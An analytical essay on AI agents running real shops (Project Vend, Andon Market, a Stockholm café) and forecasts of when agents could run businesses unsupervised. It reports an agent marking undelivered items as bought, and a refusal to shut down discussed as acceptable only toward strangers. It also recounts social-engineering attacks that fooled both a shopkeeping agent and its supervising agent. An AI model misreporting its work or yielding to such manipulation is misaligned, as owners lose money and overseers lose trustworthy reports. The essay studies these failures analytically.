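In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest time horizon in METR's original paper (56 minutes), run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing.

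The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. A second *Project Vend* (2025) report that December found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. However, the agent could not pay for anything, so a person checked every purchase. Staff also helped it out of several awkward situations with customers. Neither phase was unsupervised, and the better results came from new models, new tools and human help together.

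Andon Labs also ran machines at other AI and technology companies. By August 2025 it had installed seven, which had made more than $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) states that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened. People also reviewed some of the agents' emails. When one customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms, the agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license some, but a reviewer stopped the message.

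### Customers, staff and promises

None of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a human, so an agent can't fail them by being too agreeable. Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked, and let others use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

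Task length can't explain this failure. Refusing a discount takes a person less than a minute, and on METR's typical curve, an agent with a 56-minute horizon has about a 97% chance of success on one-minute tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs both suspect that the agents fail because training them to be helpful assistants makes them eager to please whoever is writing to them.

In the second phase, Anthropic added a supervising agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive. Its pressure changed the form of the generosity more than the amount. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

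METR's tasks don't test managing staff either, because they involve no colleagues. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready but failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

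That summer Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, and nearly broke labour law. Some of this leniency may be good management, since one clerk praised Luna's flexibility, but tolerating such frequent lateness is harder to defend.

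A shopkeeper also has to keep track of many commitments at once, whereas METR measures success on one task at a time. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* magazine asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy items for the attendees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and marked some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent does really well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Filling each order was probably a far shorter task than the agent's time horizon.

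### People who look for weaknesses on purpose

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal put a Claudius machine in its newsroom and let its journalists try to outwit it. One of them invented a company rule, told the agent that it was breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account, in which every price dropped to zero. According to the newspaper's article as republished by To Vima, within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes".

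The machine the journalists tested lost more than $1,000 in three weeks, while the agent in Anthropic's offices had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the journalists tested the older set-up as well as the newer one. But differences between the customers probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic thinks its own agent did better partly because staff had grown tired of pressing it for deals.

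METR's tasks have no rivals who study the agent's mistakes and adapt to them. The half-life model assumes a constant hazard, which may be roughly right for random mistakes but can't be for mistakes that other people are trying to cause.

Imagine a shop whose customers try to trick the agent five times a day, where each new trick has a 2% chance of working. Over 20 days they make 100 attempts. The number that succeed depends on what happens after the first success:

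| After a trick works | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nobody repeats it | 2 |
| Customers repeat it, and the agent closes the loophole after five more uses | 11 |
| Customers repeat it, and the agent never closes the loophole | 57 |

In the last case, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 2% to 100% as soon as one customer finds a trick. An early trial would often miss the problem, because in every row there is a 60% chance that the first 25 attempts all fail.

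The hazard also depends on how often people try. It takes about 34 attempts to reach an even chance that at least one has worked, which means a week at five attempts a day or eight months at one attempt a week. The same agent doing the same work would have very different half-lives in a newsroom and in a quiet office, and an owner could not learn which to expect from any task suite. Andon Labs reports that its machines usually faced several attempts a day at each site.

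Someone who opens a hundred small AI-run shops and hopes to keep the survivors needs the shops to fail independently, but copies of an agent share its weaknesses. If customers in each shop make five attempts a day to trick the agent and tell one another what works, the chance that no trick succeeds on the first day is about 0.004%, and a trick that succeeds in one shop then works in all hundred.

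Adding a second agent as a check runs into the same difficulty, because a trick that exploits a weakness in the underlying model may fool both agents. Two supervisors that each miss 10% of errors would let only 1% past both if their misses were independent. In the newsroom, staff forged a board resolution, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that Claudius and Seymour Cash both accepted it.

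Customers who look for an agent's weaknesses can also choose the ones that lose the most money. An agent on one of Andon Labs' office machines offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent agreed, at a loss of $49,000 on paper, or three and a half times the sales of all seven machines to date. Elsewhere, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person still had to approve it, but either error could have ruined a business without that check.

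Agents seem to have improved since then. In the Fortune test, an editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that was fooled 2% of the time would also pass most short tests. Vendo also refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Refusing a stranger is sensible, but an agent that refused its owner would be worse than one that gives discounts. An agent therefore has to distinguish its owner from strangers, even though people will keep trying to pass as the owner.

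### Premises, deliveries and hired hands

An agent working on a METR task can check its surroundings by opening a file or running a command, whereas one running a shop depends on photos, deliveries and what people tell it. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

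Luna has a similar problem with photos of the shop floor. It repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A person in the room would not repeat this mistake.

Hired workers can fill much of this gap while the AI still runs the business unsupervised, but they also use their own judgement. The same clerk sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. These choices are small and probably not logged, but together they mean that the shop's record partly reflects the clerk's competence.

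Robots would remove the need for that hidden help if they could do the work. Andon Labs tested an early version of this idea in 2025 with Butter-Bench, in which language models control a robot that delivers items, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend Testing Autonomous AI Agents*. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026) reports a much more extensive trial in Shanghai in 2026, in which six humanoid robots served customers, prepared food and restocked shelves in a convenience store for 24 hours. They completed 1,730 tasks, or about one every five minutes per robot if all six worked throughout.

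Two of the six failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and inventory. An agent that relies on a robot's stock count will order the wrong amounts if the count is wrong. One livestreamed day also can't show how often the robots would need help over a month. For now, it is simpler to pay people to do the physical work, so that work is more of an expense than a barrier to an agent running a shop.

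### Slow feedback and no final score

The café took in more than $5,700 in its first month or so, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026), and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so the low balance did not prove that the café was failing. Set-up costs were less of an explanation by November, when the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). If customers spend $10 each, sales on those days are under $100, compared with about $200 a day in the first month.

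On many days, the fees for running the language model match or exceed the café's revenue. GPT-6 Astra's fees in Vending-Bench were about $2.20 per simulated day. If running Mona costs even $20 a day, the real café's fees are about nine times as high. A cheaper model would help, and so would more customers, because the agent reads and writes much the same messages whether ten people come in or a hundred.

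The San Francisco shop has lost more, though accounts differ on how much. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot in September, found that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 after five months, a loss of $40,000. The Hustle reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. At $7,500 a month, rent alone would come to $37,500 over five months. If the wages of two full-time employees come out of the same budget, the larger loss seems more plausible.

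An agent can't tell from low sales what it did wrong. The problem could be the shop's stock, its prices, the neighbourhood or the novelty of talking to an AI at the till. Finding out by experiment is slow when a shop has only ten purchases a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in purchases at the usual significance level, the shop would need about six weeks of sales before a change and another six after it, even if sales otherwise varied only by chance. A shop with 200 purchases a day would need less than three days on each side.

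The agents also fail to act on clear feedback. Luna often reorders products that don't sell. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and none in time on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona loses track of old orders once they drop out of the text that the model can process at one time. Better notes might fix that, but a failure like Claudius's return to discounts would be harder to fix because the agent had already identified the problem and announced a solution.

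A METR task ends when the agent submits its work, so a repair only has to be correct once. An agent running a shop that decides to stop giving discounts has to refuse them to every later customer, and a lease costs money for years. Andon Market's rent adds up to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the budget of its agent, Luna. Andon Labs' founders signed that lease, so Luna didn't make the most expensive decision in the business.

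Like Vending-Bench, the shop has no pass mark. Two weeks after the shop opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely and had never expected the shop to make much money. A human manager might also have lost money there. Nobody has opened a second Andon Market with a human in charge, so we can't tell from the losses how far an agent falls short of a competent shopkeeper.

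### Demands that an owner can avoid or pay others to meet

Some of the worst episodes came from setup choices that an ordinary owner wouldn't make. Most vending machines have no chat channel, so customers can't talk their way into a discount. A till that rejects prices below cost would have stopped the newsroom's giveaway, and if the owner programs that limit before opening, nobody has to correct the agent later. The limit also prevents the agent from clearing old stock at a loss, but a cautious owner would gladly accept that.

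Simple procedures also helped. One of the most effective changes in the second phase of Project Vend was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also gave it a way to collect payment before ordering, which removes the risk that a customer requests an expensive item and never pays. These changes took Anthropic months at most, and none required training a model to run shops.

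Buying in expertise is less straightforward, because an agent must first recognize that it needs help. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. A lawyer would have caught this, and an agent can pay for one, but neither agent saw a reason to ask. An owner could require legal review of every contract, which would be safe but expensive for a small business selling from a fridge.

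The agents also handled some work that many new owners dread. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Lichtenberg says the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. In *On Running a Real Business*, a statement made 13 days after the San Francisco shop opened, its agent Luna lists consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. Written instructions, official forms and emails are closer to models' training data than managing a stock of ageing tomatoes is.

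An agent running a real business also gets help that METR's tests forbid, because customers complain, suppliers ask about odd orders and employees report what they see. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal effectively countered exploitative requests, and friendly customers sometimes did this unprompted. An agent that gets such help still counts as unsupervised as long as it makes the correction itself. A barista who mentions that the café has no stove gives Mona information, and Mona can still decide what to do about the eggs, but baristas who drop sandwiches from the menu because the bread hasn't come are making the decision themselves.

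Lukas Petersson thinks AI agents can already run vending machines. In June 2026 he said of the one at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He estimated that agents could run a business like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in perhaps five. He has an obvious interest in the answer and gave no supporting figures. Still, the order makes sense, since a vending machine needs no staff rota, little conversation and hardly any premises, and Anthropic's own results had improved markedly by the end of 2025.

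He and Lichtenberg also describe the shop and the café as running without human decision-makers, but SFGate's reporter wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. A log of every approval, refusal and correction would be better evidence of how much people are involved than a bank balance. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents. Ordinary shops with ordinary customers would be a fairer test than a newsroom where journalists were trying to get a free PlayStation, if the shops' owners record each time they step in.

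## Dates that follow from different assumptions

None of the AI-run shops and cafés has yielded a time horizon, so forecasts for unsupervised businesses still have to start from horizons measured on software tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours on 20 November 2026. If METR's latest trend continues, that horizon will reach a working month in less than a year. Other, equally defensible assumptions put the date when AI agents can run a business unsupervised in the 2030s.

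### Counting doublings from 27 hours

The time until agents reach a target is

$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T \times q \times R}{27}\right)$$

*T* is the length of the target task in hours, and *D* is the doubling time in months. *R* is the horizon ratio, which is 1 if agents are as good at business work as at METR's software tasks. *q* adjusts for the success rate. It is 1 at 50% and, under the half-life model, 69 at 99%.

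For a 167-hour working month at 50% success, the fraction is 6.2, which is 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 9.5 months. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, using both METR's latest doubling time and the seven-month doubling time it found for 2019 to 2025. The number of months from November 2026 is in brackets.

| Target and assumptions | Doublings | Software horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Software horizon doubles every 7 months |
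|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on a working month | 2.6 | September 2027 (9.5) | June 2028 (18) |
| 50% on a working year | 6.2 | October 2028 (22) | July 2030 (43) |
| 99% on a working month | 8.7 | July 2029 (31) | December 2031 (61) |
| 50% on a working month, horizon ratio 33 | 7.7 | March 2029 (28) | May 2031 (54) |
| 50% on a working month, horizon ratio 100 | 9.3 | September 2029 (33) | April 2032 (65) |
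| 99% on a working month, horizon ratio 33 | 13.8 | January 2031 (50) | December 2034 (96) |
| 50% on a working month, horizon ratio 33, business horizon doubles half as fast | 7.7 | June 2031 (55) | November 2035 (107) |

Nobody has measured a horizon ratio for running a business. The ratio of 33 is Naam's figure for research inside OpenAI at 80% success, and 100 is the top of the range that METR found for computer use in 2025. At 50% success, OpenAI's record gave a ratio nearer 12, which would move the date in the fourth row from March 2029 to October 2028. The ratio could also exceed 100, since METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A ratio of 1,000 would put a working month at 50% success in August 2030, even at the faster pace.

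### Which assumption moves the date most

Each of the following changes, made alone, pushes the forecast date past September 2027. If METR's horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the date is only 4 months later. A seven-month doubling time adds 9 months, a target of one working year adds 13, a horizon ratio of 33 adds 18, and requiring 99% success adds 22.

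The doubling time matters more when agents need more doublings. It looks like one of the less important assumptions in that list only because a working month at 50% success is just 2.6 doublings away. With 99% success and a ratio of 33, agents need 13.8 doublings, and going from 3.6 to seven months per doubling then delays the date by almost four years.

How fast horizons grow in business work can change the date the most, and it is also the assumption about which the least is known. If business horizons double half as fast as software horizons, a ratio of 33 delays a horizon of one working month to June 2031. At the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's driving system, it would arrive in September 2039. If business horizons doubled one and a half times as fast as software horizons, it would arrive in June 2028, nine months after the date for software.

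The length of tasks that AI can complete may grow more slowly in business than in software. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees with industry researchers that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on huge numbers of chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. If so, models could quickly become able to complete much longer software tasks while their judgement about stock or staff improves at an ordinary pace.

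Not knowing which failure model is right makes the date less certain for an owner who wants high reliability, but not for one who accepts even odds. At 99% reliability, replacing the half-life model with the Weibull curve of shape 0.6 raises *q* from 69 to about 1,160, and the forecast for a month of unsupervised operation moves from July 2029 to September 2030.

### Growth that speeds up or slows down

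The table also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. That may not hold, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for AI, and because the pace of progress can change. The next table shows the number of months to three of the targets if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter or 10% longer than the one before.

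| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on a working month | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% on a working year | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 99% on a working month, horizon ratio 33 | 28 | 50 | 98 |

The shape of the trend hardly affects the forecast date for agents completing software tasks that take a person a working month, with a 50% chance of success. But the date when agents can reliably run a business for a month is almost six years later if the trend slows mildly than if it accelerates mildly, and METR's data isn't enough to tell which is happening.

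If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on), the doublings never add up to more than 36 months. The horizon would therefore become infinite in November 2029, and agents would reach every target before then, whatever the horizon ratio or the success rate. This result shouldn't be taken literally, but it explains why forecasters who expect acceleration care so little about the other details of this calculation. Cotra argues that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

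Growth could slow to its old pace. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until November 2027 and every seven months after that, the software month still arrives in September 2027, before the slowdown. The software year moves from October 2028 to July 2029, and the reliable business month moves from January 2031 to December 2033.

A plateau would affect the forecast more than any delay. If the horizon doubled three more times and then stopped at 216 hours, agents would have better than even odds of completing a month of software work, but they would never reach any other target in the table of dates.

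### When the agent can repair most of its errors

All these dates assume that agents become able to run a business once they can complete tasks of a certain length. Opus 4.6's survival in Vending-Bench suggests that there may be no such length for a shop whose work consists of many short, linked tasks. The date for such a shop depends on how much errors cost.

Imagine a small online shop that takes 60 hours of decisions a month and would earn $3,000 a month if nobody made mistakes. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours on this work makes an error every *h*/ln 2 hours on average. If *w* is the number of hours of decisions, *c* the average loss per error and *m* the monthly profit without errors, the shop breaks even when

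$$h = \ln 2 \times \frac{w \times c}{m}$$

At a horizon ratio of 33, today's 27-hour agent would have a horizon of 49 minutes on this work. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the shop breaks even on these dates:

| Average loss per error | Horizon needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.4 hours | February 2027 |
| $500 | 6.9 hours | October 2027 |
| $3,000 | 42 hours | August 2028 |

Breaking even won't satisfy most owners. To keep half of the $3,000, the agent needs twice the horizon, which takes another 3.6 months.

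Even so, all three dates are earlier than March 2029, when an agent with the same horizon ratio would have a 50% chance of completing a working month without an error. The agent in the middle row makes about six errors a month when the shop breaks even.

In the formula, halving the average loss per error has exactly the same effect as doubling the horizon. If losses build up steadily until the agent notices the problem, noticing it in half the time also has this effect. An owner may therefore be able to bring the date forward by several months by setting limits on prices and order sizes, which can be done right away. Agents that are better at repairing their own errors would also reduce the average loss, and this ability might improve faster or slower than the software horizon.

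Fatal errors need a separate calculation, because a single error can close a shop that is profitable on average. The online shop takes 720 hours of decisions a year. For a 95% chance of surviving the year, the agent needs a horizon of 97 hours if one error in 100 is fatal, but only 9.7 hours if one in 1,000 is. At a ratio of 33, it would reach the 97-hour horizon in December 2028 and the 9.7-hour horizon a year earlier, in December 2027.

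The dollar amounts and shares of fatal errors are invented, and an owner would have to replace them with figures from a real shop. But on this view, AI would become able to run some businesses unsupervised years before others, so no single month would apply to all of them. A vending machine that can lose at most a week's stock could be left to AI long before a café with a lease, employees and food that can make people ill.

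### Published forecasts for software and AI research

Kwa and colleagues published the forecast closest to the top row of the table of dates. They extended their trend to a horizon of one working month and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The seven-month column now gives June 2028, at the start of that range, and the 3.6-month column gives a date about nine months earlier. They were forecasting software tasks, and described the extrapolation as naive. They calculated that their long-run conclusion would hold even if their horizons were off by a factor of ten, because at their doubling time such an error would delay the date by less than two years.

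In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt made a stricter version of the same forecast, writing that 80% success on one-month tasks by the start of 2028 seemed unlikely. That still looks right, even though progress has sped up since. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon of 27 hours, as is usual on METR's tasks, it reaches one month of work (167 hours) between April and June 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling. To get there by the start of 2028, it would have to double every 2.6 to 2.9 months.

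The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will replace programmers and researchers at AI companies. Its dates have moved back and forth by years. Its *AI 2027* described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%.

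The forecast that depended most directly on task length was *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April. It estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and reduced the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one.

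Starting from the November horizon, the 80% horizon needs between 8.2 and 8.8 doublings to reach 2,000 hours. At a constant pace of four months per doubling, it would get there in the second half of 2029. The earlier median of mid-2028 presumably relies on growth that speeds up as AI contributes to research. The choice of curve shape thus moves the forecast by more than a year, even though the forecast seems to come from the task-length trend.

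By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies instead of task length (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They call it a huge weakness of the task-length method that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They also point out that people strongly disagree about how far growth in horizons will accelerate. METR's tasks resemble an engineer's job far more than a shopkeeper's. If the horizon can't be converted into a date for automating engineers' work, a date for automating shopkeepers' work deserves even less confidence.

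Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast in November that a company could replace its human researchers with AI in 2027. The methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date comes from extending engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The earliest comes from the full model, after discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Even the model of their most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

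None of the methods in the November summary extrapolates task length. The forecast also holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the same article calls for a pause or a slower pace.

### Forecasts that reach business work

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define it as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would include managing a shop. The forecast therefore implies a date for business, but on different reasoning from the table. In this forecast, AI first takes over AI research, which then speeds up enormously and produces systems that are good at nearly everything. If this happens, the horizon ratio for business would shrink quickly and most of the dates in the table would be far too late. If AI takes over research but the gains stay mostly in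 software and mathematics, the date for business might barely change.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, follows the same route with less precise dates. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field would follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

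In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything and aren't close to doing most jobs. His example is that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't work as his video editor. He argues that AI could still master AI research first, because a computer can check many of the results, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AI could then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

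A commenter objects to Patel that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model can improve its score on a bad measure without becoming more useful. Patel replies that important advances have often spread well beyond the test they were built for. Developers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. This is good evidence that better methods generalise, but weaker evidence that they generalise evenly enough for models to run a shop within a year or so.

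Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil puts the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

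Comparing medians makes Erdil and Kokotajlo sound further apart than they are. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and otherwise expects decades of gradual progress, can easily have a median of 2040. Raising the 20% to just over 50% moves the median to before 2029, even if nothing else in the forecast changes. Both agreed that the difference in their probabilities wasn't huge.

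Full automation is also a much more demanding target than an agent that can run a shop. Somebody with a median of 2040 for automating the whole economy could, without contradiction, expect AI-run online shops in 2028. Erdil's expectations for the end of 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating a game takes many hours of decisions that depend on earlier ones, but the game gives quick feedback and lets the player start again.

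Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs is the only one of these forecasters who has directly forecast when AI will run businesses. His June 2026 estimates amount to mid-2028 for a company like Walmart and mid-2031 for health care. These dates match the two ends of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave for month-long software tasks, but only by coincidence, because Petersson's dates aren't based on task length. As Lichtenberg reports them, they depend on regulation and on how unpredictable the physical work is, and Petersson expects AI to be smarter than people within two or three years anyway.

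That may be the right way to order businesses, but it assumes the agent's judgement will improve on its own. Neither regulation nor the lack of a robot caused the misjudged orders and forgotten policies at Andon Labs' shop and café. A company like Walmart also has thousands of sites, so an agent running it would have to handle far more than the hundred parallel requests that Petersson said would overwhelm his agent.

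Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one, to see where it fails and how far it is from replacing people completely. This would produce better evidence than any forecast here, and a company could start now. The test would show how often the agent's decisions differ from the managers', but not how the agent would recover from its own mistakes, because real customers would never react to them.

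### Why "can" comes before "is commonly done"

The dates in the table are estimates of when the best agent will be able to run a business unsupervised. Most owners may start using such an agent later, and that delay could be longer than any of the differences between the table's columns.

Part of the gap is the time needed to gather evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in no more than 1% of months would take about 300 months of shop operation without a failure. That could be 25 shops for a year or 300 shops for a month. The one-month test is quicker, but it would miss a tax return due in the spring or a lease that becomes unaffordable only in winter.

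At the current pace of progress, an agent will be badly out of date by the end of a year-long trial. A lender or insurer that wants a full year of records can therefore get them only for an older agent, and the faster AI improves, the less useful those records are for judging the agent now on sale. They could still serve as a lower limit on its performance if newer agents were always better at running businesses, but in Vending-Bench they weren't.

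Once agents can run a business, its owner still has to decide whether to let them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if one takes self-improving AI seriously. Many shops have managers under contract, leases that assume a person is in charge, and owners who enjoy the work. Suppose that agents become able to run small online shops in October 2027, and that a tenth of the remaining owners hand over control each year. Half of the shops would have an AI manager in about May 2034. That delay of about six and a half years matters much more than getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two.

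New companies could shorten the time before AI agents run businesses unsupervised. Petersson thinks established firms should worry most about competitors that start with almost no people. Such a company has no manager to replace, and its founder can choose a business in which errors do little damage. If AI-run shops spread mainly this way, their number would depend on how quickly new shops open and old ones close. Owners who didn't want an AI manager might still lose customers to shops that have one.

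AI agents could be commonly used to run businesses before they can do so reliably. Someone who opens a hundred tiny shops in the hope that a few survive may not wait for a trial. Counting AI-run businesses would then give too early an estimate of when agents become reliable, though waiting for ordinary shops to switch would give one that is too late.
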